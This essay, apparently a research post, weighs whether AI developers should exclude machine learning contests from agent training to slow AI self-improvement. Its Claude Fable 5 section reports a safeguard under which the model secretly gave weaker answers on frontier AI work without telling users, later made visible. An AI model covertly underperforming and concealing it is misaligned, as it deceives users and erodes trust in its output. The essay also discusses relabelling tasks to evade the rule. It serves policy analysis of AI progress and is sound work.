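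Other machine learning tasks are also easy to produce, however. PostTrainBench Lite, another test in the GPT-6 Astra card, gives an agent five hours and one chip to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. OpenAI made its 12 tasks by pairing three models with four benchmarks, and pairing ten models with 20 benchmarks would make 200. Improving a language model is far closer to frontier research than modelling a table of loans is, and a program can grade the result. The exclusion rule would forbid these tasks even if it exempted Kaggle-style contests.

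It is unclear what share of machine learning engineering tasks an exemption would allow, because developers seldom publish the mix of tasks they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the training of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 only in general terms in their system cards. Contests may well make up a large share of the public environments for machine learning engineering but a small share of the private ones.

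### Breadth and the 2023 proposal

An exemption gives developers a reason to describe a task in whatever words the exemption uses. Without one, an inspector only has to check whether the agent trains a model on data and is scored on the result.

The closest published argument for a broad exclusion concerns pretraining data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 forum post, suggests starting by removing all the machine learning papers on a large preprint server and the main forums for discussing AI alignment (how to make AI systems act as their developers intend). The aim was to limit what models know about themselves and about human oversight, not to weaken their research skill. The author accepted that finer distinctions were possible but preferred to risk removing too much, since a fair number of documents would slip through any filter. They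 guessed that removing these few sources would take out about 80% of the relevant material.

One worry was that removing high-quality technical text would make models less capable in general, because such text might help them reason. The author replied that the text was a small part of the training data, so a large loss would be surprising, and that developers should accept whatever loss there was. But the author was confident only about the forum posts, and made an exception for the machine learning papers. The argument is weaker still for reinforcement learning, where a small amount of material can matter a great deal. Du and colleagues, among others, reported large gains in medal rates from only a few hundred contests.

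A commenter objected that filtering out entire sites was "too broad and too crude to have much benefit" and suggested that a language model could instead search the data for narrow topics, such as how developers will test AI systems for deception. The author conceded that the filter could be much more targeted and described the original version as "the broadest and crudest thing that will work".

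The same objection applies to the exclusion rule. A rule with no exemption would exclude the lender's contest in order to exclude much larger neural networks. Its supporters would also still have to justify its boundary. OpenAI's self-improvement tests include writing kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, and Anthropic's research suite includes a compiler task. Agents could get better at both without training a model, so someone would have to decide whether the rule covers them.

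Anthropic adopted a much narrower restriction to address a related concern, that Claude Fable 5 could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. The model comes with classifiers, programs that detect certain kinds of request. Anthropic says that those for AI development target work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. None of these examples resembles modelling a table of loans. The classifiers show that a developer worried about the pace of AI can try to separate frontier work from the rest, but they restrict what users can do with a finished model, so they don't show what Anthropic thinks about training tasks.

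### Which mistake is easier to undo

Anthropic also says it prioritized robustness and coverage in the new classifiers so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would make them more precise later. Applying the same approach to training would mean starting with a broad exclusion and relaxing it if contests turned out to be harmless.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that practice on contests speeds up AI research enough to justify excluding them. A mistaken exemption costs h per month and takes T_h months to undo, while a mistaken exclusion costs c per month and takes T_c months to undo. Exclusion has the lower expected cost when

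p·h·T_h > (1 − p)·c·T_c

Suppose that wrongly exempting contests and wrongly excluding them do equal harm per month, but that an exemption takes 18 months to undo and an exclusion takes 6. Exclusion is then the better choice whenever the probability that contests are harmful is above 25%, so it can be right even if they are probably harmless. If a mistaken exclusion does three times as much harm per month as a mistaken exemption, the threshold rises to 50%, and exclusion loses the advantage it had from being quicker to undo. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how much harm a mistaken exclusion does as well as on how quickly a developer can reverse it.

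There is some evidence that an exclusion would be quick to reverse. In the second stage of imitation, Du and colleagues used recorded sessions totalling about 302 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A pretraining set of a trillion tokens would be more than 3,000 times as large. A developer could add this much practice to an existing model without repeating its pretraining. The 2023 forum post relies on the same possibility. Its author suggested that developers train a model without the sensitive material, check that it is safe, and then fine-tune it on that material if they want help with alignment research.

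An exemption is harder to reverse once the skill has spread. All 412 of the contest sessions that Du and colleagues kept for that stage came from another model, GLM-5.2. A developer that later withdrew a model like GLM-5.2 could not recall the sessions others had already recorded or the weights they had downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can reverse an exemption more easily, since it can leave contests out of its next model's training and retire the old model.

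The ease of reversing an exclusion is also a weakness. If training on a few hundred million tokens can restore most of the skill, a developer that ignores the rule can acquire it with as little training, and so can anyone who fine-tunes a model with public weights. The exclusion would then mainly delay the developers that follow it.

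## The case for permitting all of these tasks

A supporter of a full exemption would say this delay is not worth having, because an agent that improves at modelling contests does not bring the next frontier model any closer. The models it builds predict things like late payments or crop yields, and nobody builds a language model out of them. Frontier research depends on work that contests leave out. Programs were also choosing and tuning models for tables years before language-model agents existed. The argument depends, too, on agents learning skills one at a time, so that practice on tables mostly teaches them about tables. Apparently nobody has published this case as a whole either.

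### The loan model and the next language model

Some research results do feed directly into the next AI system. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one kind in a November 2026 video for investors, parts of which Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog. Brown calls these results "compute multipliers". Anthropic's effective computing power E is its physical computing power C times all the multipliers it has found:

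E = C × m_1 × m_2 × …

With 100 units of physical computing power and a multiplier of 4, Anthropic could train a model that would otherwise have needed 400 units. A second multiplier of 1.5 would raise that to 600. Brown expects Claude will be able to find multipliers by itself, and this feedback loop worries supporters of the exclusion rule.

A better model of loans or crop yields helps the lender or the farmer but does not change the cost of Anthropic's next training run. Willison quotes the first version of Anthropic's restrictions on frontier development work. The company expected those restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which presumably does not include requests for loan models.

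Some tables, however, are about language models. *RegMix* (2024) uses gradient boosting to choose the mixture of texts on which to train one. The method starts by training many tiny language models, each on a different mixture, and recording how well they do. The figures in this example are invented:

| Small run | Web text | Code | Books | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 3.42 |
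| 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.35 |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3.38 |
| Untried mixture | 55% | 25% | 20% | ? |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. LightGBM, a popular program for gradient boosting, learns to predict the last column from the others, just as it could predict days late from income and debt. Researchers can then use its predictions to compare untried mixtures, and train a large model on the most promising one. In *RegMix*, the tiny models had 1 million weights, and the predictions had a 97% correlation with the results of models 1,000 times larger. *QuaDMix* (2025) applies a similar method to selecting training documents, using 3,000 small runs. LightGBM predicted the results of those runs better than two versions of an older regression method.

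A tabular model can therefore help to build a language model. But fitting the trees is a minor part of the work, since the table has a few thousand rows at most and a standard program can fit them in seconds. Most of the compute goes into training the small language models that fill the table, which isn't classical predictive modelling. An agent that had become slightly better at boosting by training on contests would add little.

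The bigger difficulty is that the exclusion rule concerns the agent's skill, not the loan model it builds. The loan model has no further use once the grader has scored its predictions, because the outcomes of those loans are already known. The update to the agent's weights remains and affects everything the agent does afterwards.

Exempting tasks because their product is useless to an AI laboratory would also permit too much. If a developer turned the NanoGPT test into an environment, nobody would want the small language model that the agent trained there either, yet the rule would exclude that kind of practice first. To defend this argument, a supporter of exemption has to claim that an agent that models loans learns mainly about loans. That may be true, but the uselessness of the product does not show which skills the agent learns.

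### What contests leave out

The claim that contests leave out much of what makes frontier research hard is easier to defend. An agent in a typical contest works on one chip with software that already runs. Anthropic uses four families of chips, and Brown explains that each needs its own software. Adding a new family used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026, according to Brown, Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. This is a company's account of itself to investors, but it does show what the work involves, and that work is unlike fitting decision trees to tabular data.

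The lender can also recover easily from a bad model, because it can fit 100 models in an afternoon and keep the best. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) notes that developers typically train their largest models only once, on their best guess at the data mixture. Learning to try many models and pick the one with the best leaderboard score doesn't teach an agent to make a single expensive decision well.

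A contest organiser also chooses what the entrants will study, and agents still do poorly at making that choice themselves. In *leogao's shortform*, an online series of notes, leogao argues that AI could automate the routine of searching for an error message and trying fixes until the code works, and still be quite far from automating frontier research. One commenter agreed that such an AI could be far off in ability, but not necessarily in time, because going from no skill to a little can take longer than going from a little to a lot.

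A simple formula shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that contest-like work takes up a share s of research time, and that practice on contests makes agents k times faster at it. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If the work that contests cover takes up 20% of a researcher's time (s) and becomes five times faster (k), the researcher's work as a whole becomes 1.19 times faster. Even an infinite k would raise that factor only to 1.25. If s is 60%, the same fivefold gain gives 1.92. Contests can therefore leave out a great deal and still matter, as long as the part they cover takes up much of a researcher's time.

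An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that this part is not trivial. In March 2026 he left a coding agent to work for two days on training a small language model (Fortune, 2026). *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains that the agent could edit only the training code file, while the data and the evaluation stayed fixed, and that it kept a change if the score improved after a brief training run. After about 700 experiments it had found about 20 improvements, including a fix for a missing multiplier that Karpathy had overlooked in code he had already tuned carefully. Together they cut the training time of a larger but still small model from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

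In Brown's terms that is a multiplier of about 1.12, and twelve such multipliers would combine to make 4 if their effects did not overlap. The agent worked much as the lender does in a hyperparameter search, except that the agent could rewrite the code as well as change the settings. This was not a controlled study, and Karpathy chose the problem, the score and the limits himself. But when agents handle a laboratory's small experiments, its researchers are free to work on the rest, and the exclusion rule is supposed to slow this kind of partial automation too.

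Small experiments are useful to a frontier laboratory only if their results hold at larger sizes. *RegMix* calls its version of this assumption the "rank invariance hypothesis", which is that a data mixture that beats another for tiny models will also beat it for large ones. Where this holds, small experiments save a lot of compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text, so one of the larger models in *RegMix*, with 1 billion weights and 25 billion tokens, takes about as much compute as 25,000 of the tiny ones. *MixMin* (2025) also used small models to find mixtures that improved larger ones, in every case by one measure and in most cases by another.

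These larger models are still tiny by frontier standards. The one in *RegMix* took about 1.5 × 10^20 operations to train, and California's threshold for a frontier model is more than 600,000 times higher. The premise that contests leave out what matters is therefore sound for the infrastructure and the final, compute-intensive decisions, but weak for the small experiments that inform those decisions.

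### Automated modelling before language-model agents

Programs could do much of the lender's modelling well before anyone trained a language model to act as an agent. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, means software that chooses a predictive method and its settings without a person's help. Auto-WEKA, one of the first such systems, treated this as a single problem:

(a*, λ*) = argmin L(a, λ)

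Here a is a method, such as boosted trees or regression, λ is a set of hyperparameters for that method, and L is the validation error. Suppose the lender allows 100 combinations of hyperparameters for boosted trees, 20 for regression and 80 for a small neural network. A grid search would fit all 200 models, while a random search might fit 40. Auto-WEKA and a later system, Auto-sklearn, use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the errors so far to estimate which untried combinations are promising, then tries one of those next. *AutonoML* (2020), a review of the field, credits a series of advances in optimisation with making it effective to leave the choice to a computer.

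Simpler searches also did well. According to *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), H2O AutoML was perhaps the most widely used system of its day, particularly in Kaggle contests, and it often beat its rivals using only random search. Other programs automated feature engineering. *One button machine for automating feature engineering in relational databases* (2017) deals with data spread over several linked tables. For example, if the lender kept applicants in one table and their past payments in another, such software could try the average or latest payment as a new column.

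De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues report in *Automating Data Science* (2021) that Auto-sklearn significantly outperformed human experts in one track of a 2015/2016 contest for AutoML systems. Amazon and Google were selling AutoML tools by early 2018. A supporter of exemption can conclude that the rule would keep agents from being trained to do something computers have done for about a decade without causing an intelligence explosion.

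AutoML left much of data science to people. De Bie and colleagues divide the field into four parts: preparing the data, exploring it, building a model and using the results. They found automation most successful in model building, because its goal is precise and depends little on the subject. But preparing the data takes an estimated 80% of the human effort in a typical project. In one study of how warming affects tundra shrubs, researchers had to match plant measurements to temperatures by place and date, reconcile different spellings of plant names, and remove absurd values before they could fit a model. Exploration was even harder to automate, because it includes deciding which questions to ask. De Bie and colleagues thought most data preparation was unlikely to be fully automated in the near future, but agents have since taken on some of it, including most of the work of preparing Du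 and colleagues' 160 contest tasks.

The AutoML precedent offers limited reassurance, because an AutoML system searches a fixed set of options. Du and colleagues' formula for a modelling task has the same form as Auto-WEKA's, but their agent searches among all the programs it can write. Auto-sklearn can use its experience with earlier tables to choose a better starting point on the next one. It can't use that experience to debug a language model's training run, whereas an agent uses the same weights for both jobs. A decade of harmless AutoML therefore shows that automated modelling of tables is harmless as a product, but it is little evidence about the skill an agent gains by practising it. One branch of AutoML, neural architecture search, also designs neural networks, which is much closer to frontier research.

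The precedent also makes an exemption less necessary. If software can already choose and tune the lender's model, an agent can run that software, which the exclusion rule allows, and doesn't need to practise the work itself. It can also practise cleaning tables, because that involves no model training. Without an exemption, it would miss the judgement that people add to AutoML. In the contest that Auto-sklearn won, experts could still significantly improve the best systems' models by adjusting them by hand. An exemption might teach agents to do that, but this part of the skill also seems the most likely to be useful in AI research.

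### One research skill or many

The case for permitting these tasks depends on how agents learn. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they get to practise and do not draw on a single general intelligence. He points to models that outscored law graduates on the bar exam but still lost at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which says an engineer spends about a week making one environment to fix one observed failure. If skill at one task spread easily to others, developers would have little reason to buy environments that each fix a single failure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies build environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, although people don't have to rehearse every program they might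 use.

Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate this by now if it did. The purchases are weak evidence that it generalises poorly. A developer might buy a separate environment for Excel because general skills don't transfer to it, or because specific practice is the quickest way to improve a product.

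In an online forum debate, one participant applied the narrow view to machine learning research itself. They thought that treating "machine learning research" as one skill that will unlock all the others was the same mistake as trying to become a chess grandmaster by spending nearly all your time on the general skill of learning chess, then an hour on chess itself.

Others thought the comparison was unfair because a chess player has one goal, while a developer wants systems that can do many things and so gains more from a general ability to learn. Someone else argued that training directly on chess would have failed without the very long period of evolution that produced a brain able to learn it.

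The most interesting reply accepted that the skills are narrow. It argued that agents that learned only to build training environments and debug training runs could then teach themselves each missing skill in turn. This would resemble the way rooms of clerks did calculations by hand before there were machines for it. The first participant objected that nobody can write good exercises in a subject they don't understand, except in the few subjects where success is easy to measure. The answer was that posing a problem takes less expertise than solving it. A reader can notice a puzzle in a textbook without being able to solve it, and practising on that puzzle prepares the reader for harder ones. The first participant found this plausible but expected computing power to limit it, and thought the resulting skills would be spread over many specialised systems. *I think I agree with this*, another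 forum discussion, contains a similar disagreement. One side argues that covering every human skill with a separate environment would be too slow and expensive, while the other argues that AI companies are already building a pipeline to find valuable missing skills and create training for them.

In the debate, the participant who defended the narrow view conceded that some debugging of training runs generalises, such as noticing that a run has become unstable, choosing hyperparameters and avoiding well-known mistakes. Other debugging does not, such as noticing that a model has exploited a quirk of its environment and learned something that is useless elsewhere. Contests that involve neural networks give practice at the kind that generalises. A contest on a table of loans gives less, because boosted trees rarely become unstable in the same way, although the agent still has to choose hyperparameters.

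The narrow view supports the case for exemption, but it also implies that the exclusion rule is more effective. If agents learn only what they practise, those kept from practising frontier research will not learn to do it. The broad view has the opposite implications, as this table shows.

| How far practice carries over | Harm from exempting contests | Effect of the rest of the rule |
|---|---|---|
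| Hardly beyond the task itself | Small | Strong, because agents get no practice at frontier work |
| From contests to research, but not from ordinary programming to research | Large | Weakened by the exemption |
| From most programming to research | Small, because agents learn the skill anyway | Weak with or without the exemption |

An exemption does serious harm only in the middle row. That row can be true only if contests teach a skill that research requires and ordinary programming doesn't teach. The best candidate is the ability to tell a real improvement from a lucky score. A supporter of full exemption has to show that agents don't learn this skill from contests, that it doesn't carry over to research, or that agents would learn it elsewhere anyway.

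## The case for permitting some of these tasks, and whether the line can be applied

A partial exemption would permit the contests that teach agents little about frontier research and exclude the rest. Its supporters can accept that some contests teach a skill that research requires, but they need to separate the two groups with a line that a developer can apply and can't easily evade.

An example with invented numbers shows how much evasion such a line could survive. Suppose that training agents on table tasks brings 10 units of benefit and 2 of harm, while training them on neural-network tasks brings 6 of benefit and 15 of harm. Permitting everything is worth 16 − 17 = −1, excluding everything is worth 0, and permitting only the table tasks is worth 8. If developers pass off a fraction x of the neural-network tasks as table tasks, the line is worth

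8 − 9x

This stays above zero until x reaches 89%. If the table tasks do 9 units of harm instead of 2, the line is worth only 1 − 9x, and evasion above 11% makes it worse than excluding everything. A line that is sometimes evaded can therefore be worth having if the tasks it is meant to permit are close to harmless.

### Four tests

There are at least four ways to draw the line. No published rule seems to apply any of them to training tasks, though people draw similar distinctions elsewhere.

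1. The product test permits a task if the agent does not train or adapt a language model or any other general-purpose model.
2. The compute test permits a task if no single training run takes more than a fixed number of operations. A cap on the number of weights would work in much the same way.
3. The library test permits a task if the agent uses established modelling libraries and does not write new training algorithms.
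4. The outside-world test permits a task if the score measures how well a model predicts something in the world, such as a sale price, rather than how well or how fast a model trains.

The table applies the tests to eight environments. One involves a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. The compute test uses an assumed cap of 10^17 operations per run, which a chip doing 10^14 useful operations a second would reach in about 17 minutes.

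| Environment | Operations in one run | Product | Compute | Library | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on house prices | 4 × 10^8 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Hyperparameter search for the same trees | 4 × 10^8 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Small image classifier | 2 × 10^15 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Fine-tuning a language model to grade essays | 4 × 10^16 | Exclude | Permit | Permit | Permit |
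| Pretraining a tabular foundation model | 5 × 10^20 | Unclear | Exclude | Exclude | Unclear |
| Protein-property prediction | 3 × 10^12 | Depends on method | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Tuning a small language model's training script | 3 × 10^16 | Exclude | Permit | Exclude | Exclude |
| Language-model speed-training contest | 2 × 10^17 | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

The operation counts are rough and depend on assumed sizes. The house-price table has 1,500 sales and 80 columns, and the program fits 500 trees six levels deep. The image classifier makes 20 passes over 10,000 photographs. The essay grader has 200 million weights and processes 30 million tokens, at about six operations per weight per token. The tabular foundation model uses eight chips for a week. The protein task uses a small neural network on a table of measurements. The last two environments each use one chip,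 the first for five minutes a run and the second for 40.

### Where the tests disagree

All four tests give the same verdict on the first three environments and on the last. They split on the other four.

The essay grader fails only the product test. Its purpose is ordinary and its score measures agreement with human markers. But to build it, the agent has to load a pretrained language model, choose a learning rate and adjust the weights on worked examples. This process is also a basic step in the post-training of frontier models. A supporter of the product test would therefore exclude the essay contest, and would have to exclude many other text contests, because fine-tuning a language model is often the way to win them.

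Whether a task is permitted can depend on the method the agent chooses. In protein-property prediction, an agent passes the product test if it fits a small network to a table of measurements, but it may fail if it adapts a large model pretrained on protein sequences, much as language models are pretrained on text. The image classifier may also fail if the agent downloads a large pretrained network instead of training a small one from scratch. The developer would have to block such downloads to keep the agent from gradually shifting to the excluded method whenever it scored better.

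The compute test has a worse problem, which is that the tasks closest to frontier research can use little compute. One run of the essay grader takes slightly more operations than one five-minute run of the language-model training script, so no cap can permit the first and exclude the second. *RegMix* used tiny language models to choose data mixtures, and each took about 6 × 10^15 operations, well below both. In the speed-training contest, the baseline run takes 2.4 × 10^17 operations, which is over the cap, but an agent that succeeds in cutting the run to ten minutes reduces it to 6 × 10^16, which is under the cap. Counting all the runs in an attempt would not help much either. Twelve hours on this chip allow about 4 × 10^18 operations, and an agent can use them on a large image contest as easily as on a language model.

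An agent that changes only the settings of a language model's training script would pass the library test, because standard libraries can train a language model from scratch. The table excludes that environment on the assumption that the agent can rewrite the code, as Karpathy's agent could. The test could also exclude some tabular work, because gradient boosting programs often let users supply their own formula for the error, and it's unclear whether an agent that writes one has written a new training algorithm.

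The outside-world test comes closest to the intuition behind a partial exemption. However, a language model's loss measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and a developer could call that a prediction about the world. The rule would therefore have to state that loss on text doesn't count.

A rule requiring a task to pass all four tests would permit the first three environments and some versions of the protein task. The product and outside-world tests together give the same result, except that they don't settle whether the tabular foundation model would be permitted. The other two tests therefore add little in these cases beyond an easy check on large runs.

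The four tests sort tasks by subject, size or method, and a partial exemption assumes that the skills an agent learns divide the same way. None of the tests covers the skill most likely to matter, which is telling a real improvement from a lucky score. Hyperparameter search passes all four, yet an agent that compares 1,000 settings on one validation set constantly practises this skill.

### Tabular foundation models

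Pretraining a tabular foundation model is the hardest of the eight cases, and these models also blur the definition of classical modelling. Gradient boosting fits new trees to every table. With a tabular foundation model, the lender would supply the 90,000 complete loan records and the 10,000 incomplete ones together, and the network would output the missing values without changing its weights. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces an open model of this kind, describes training and prediction as a single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

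Tabular foundation models learn to make predictions through pretraining, mostly on synthetic tables. TabPFN, the first widely noticed model of this type, learned from millions of synthetic datasets (*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, 2026). A related model, TabICL, learned from data generated by structural causal models, which are systems of equations in which some variables determine others (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). For example, a generator might create a rule by which income and debt determine whether a borrower pays late, produce a table from that rule, and hide some of the answers for the network to predict. After training on enough different rules, the network can make good predictions on a real table it has never seen.

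The first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows, the second up to 10,000, and version 2.5 up to 50,000. TabICL can handle about 500,000, enough for all of the lender's loans.

The newest models have overtaken boosted trees on at least one public benchmark. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, states that the top ten methods on TabArena, a ranking based on 51 datasets, are all either tabular foundation models or highly optimised AutoML systems. TabPFN-3.5 leads Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, so it would be expected to win about 62% of head-to-head comparisons. The AutoML systems are no longer purely classical. *TabPFN-3* (2026) notes that one version of AutoGluon includes TabPFN v2 among the many models it combines. An agent that called AutoGluon would pass the library test and might be using a pretrained transformer without having chosen to.

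Boosted trees still outperform tabular foundation models on some data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabICL on medical tables, where a perfect score is 1. XGBoost is ahead on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.800 and 0.792 to 0.771. TabICL is ahead on diabetes, by 0.845 to 0.828, and on heart disease, by 0.904 to 0.885, but those two gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On this evidence, choosing between the two methods still takes some judgement, which is part of what an agent would learn from contests on tabular data.

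An agent that passes the loan table to an already pretrained tabular foundation model trains nothing, so the task may fall outside machine learning engineering altogether. As with AutoML, this could make an exemption for table tasks less necessary. Pretraining a new model, however, involves designing a transformer, generating synthetic data and managing a long run on several chips, and an exemption worded as "tabular tasks" would permit all of this work.

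### European definitions

Lawmakers have already tried to separate AI from older methods. The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system, and the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what falls outside that definition. If boosted trees and regression fell outside it, supporters of a partial exemption could use an existing legal boundary.

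The guidelines do not provide one. They exclude from the definition of AI programs that follow fixed rules, hand-written problem-solving methods, some aids to mathematical optimisation, and very simple predictors, such as always forecasting a share's historical average price or using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's. In the lender's example, the starting prediction of 20 days for everyone would be outside the definition. The boosted trees that improve on it learn from labelled records, and the guidelines count systems that learn this way as AI, with fraud detection as an example.

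The guidelines are less clear about regression. They mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, which could suggest that they exclude both methods. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejected that reading of the February version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that logistic regression is outside the definition only when it serves to improve optimisation, and inside when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits.

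The guidelines also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This resembles the idea behind the library test. ICCL objects that a method's age should be irrelevant, and the objection applies to training too, since an agent may learn something useful for AI research from an old technique. Conventus Law's commentary *EU* calls the exclusion for optimisation odd because many AI tools only solve optimisation problems. It also criticises the exclusion of physics-based systems because it seems to depend on their purpose rather than their technology.

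Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside the category even if its training took 10^24 operations. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability and allows exceptions in both directions, but it wanted conditions that are simple to check.

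These guidelines support the distinction in the product test, since they treat a narrow predictor differently from a language model however large the predictor is. Under them, a tabular foundation model that only fills in columns would not be general-purpose. But a developer could not copy the definition into an exclusion rule, because the language model in the speed-training contest would not count as general-purpose either. Training it takes about 2.4 × 10^17 operations, some 400,000 times below the threshold, so the rule would permit the contest that is most important to exclude. The Commission's definition is based on what a finished model can do to the public, which is very little for a tiny language model, while the exclusion rule is based on what an agent learns from training one.

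The verdict on the essay grader would also differ. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An essay contest would never come close to that. Neither set of guidelines is legally binding. They can show that an authority has found a line between narrow and general models workable, but they don't support a line between classical and modern methods.

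### Anthropic's safeguard on Claude Fable 5

The closest real example of a developer separating frontier work from the rest of machine learning is the safeguard Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The safeguard limits use rather than training, so it is evidence about whether someone can draw the line, but not about whether the exclusion rule would work.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June with a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, under which the model would answer requests about frontier language-model development less well than it could, without telling the user. Anthropic listed several ways to do this, including altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. It expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

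The secrecy caused more anger than the line itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. According to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI), critics also worried that academics could not test the model properly or do AI research in the public interest.

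Others disputed where the line fell. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to who was restricted. In a thread that Willison (2026) reposted, he argued that a laboratory worried about self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He added that he did not want to slow self-improvement. The exclusion rule partly meets his objection because it binds the developer that adopts it, not the model's users.

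Anthropic yielded to criticism the next day. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API get a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company gave national security as part of its reason and repeated that most machine learning work was unaffected. Lambert credited the company for changing quickly but thought that trust was still broken. Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category of refusals.

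Anthropic's explanation matters most for a partial exemption. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it to find its limits, while an invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the move to a visible safeguard. The 0.03% estimate described the invisible version, so it does not show how precisely the visible one separates frontier work from other work.

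Rare targets make precision difficult. If 300 requests in a million concern frontier development, and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will flag about 1,000 harmless requests, more than three times the number of real ones. Other filters on Fable 5 also flagged harmless requests. In Fable 5's first days, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

Applying the line to training tasks is easier than applying it to user requests. A developer may have hundreds or thousands of environments instead of millions of requests, it can read each one before using it, and nobody needs an answer within seconds. If 300 of 1,000 candidate environments are too close to frontier research, an error rate of one in a hundred among the other 700 removes only seven harmless tasks. But Anthropic's classifiers screen requests from strangers the company has reason to distrust,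 whereas a developer choosing training tasks applies the line to itself and benefits from getting the answer wrong.

### Relabelling

The simplest way to get around the rule is to describe a modelling task as something else. A developer could present the lender's problem as a software task in which the agent writes a function called "predict" that must pass ten automatic checks. Nine cover file formats and error messages, and the tenth requires an average error below five days on loans the agent hasn't seen. The agent has to train a model to pass the tenth check, so the task is still machine learning engineering. The label "data science" is just as flexible, because it covers both adding up sales by region, which the rule permits, and building a neural network to forecast them.

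An inspector can decide these cases by ignoring the label and checking whether the agent trains a model on data and is scored on the result. Both are true of the "predict" task, and neither is true of the sales totals.

This check is weaker against a developer that breaks frontier research into smaller tasks. Removing duplicate documents from a text collection is data cleaning, and making a multiplication routine run faster is ordinary software work. If the small training runs are already finished, predicting a small language model's loss from its data mixture, as in *RegMix*, is a tabular modelling task suited to boosted trees. The product, compute and library tests would all permit that task, and only the outside-world test gives a reason to exclude it. The first two tasks involve no model training, so they would be hard to exclude even under a rule with no exemption.

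Developers could also disguise the subject. A program like Zhou and colleagues' generator of synthetic contests could turn the data-mixture problem into one about blending fertilisers to raise crop yields, with a hidden rule copied from real language-model results. The score would then appear to measure a prediction about farming. No developer is known to have done this, and it may not be worth the effort when so many undisguised tasks are available.

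A partial exemption therefore needs one boundary between modelling and other software work, and another between permitted and excluded modelling tasks. Excluding every modelling task removes the need for the second boundary but not the first. How much this matters depends on who applies the rule. A company that adopted it sincerely would have little reason to disguise excluded tasks, although a team with a performance target might still choose a label that gets a task permitted. An outside inspector would need to see the environments themselves, because their names would reveal very little.

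### Experience stored as text

A developer can also keep the rule unchanged and give the agent contest experience without training it. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, an agent system that keeps what it learns in written notes. The system uses DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as its main model and does not change that model's weights.

The system has three stores. The first holds the code and error messages from the current round of experiments. When a round ends, a language model writes a short summary of them for the second store, recording, for example, that a certain feature is harmful or that a way of splitting the data leaks answers. At the end of a contest, it condenses everything again into general advice for the third store, such as which type of model to start with and which settings tend to work.

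Zhu and colleagues filled the third store in advance with advice from 407 Kaggle contests, none of them in MLE-bench. To find relevant advice for a new contest, the system turns a summary of the task into a list of numbers q, and compares it with the corresponding list h_n for each stored contest. It retrieves the advice from contest n if

cos(q, h_n) > δ

Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match, and δ is a chosen threshold. For a contest about apple leaf diseases, the system retrieved advice on how to crop the photographs and which pretrained network to use. It then ran its own experiments and concluded that a larger network and sharper images were decisive.

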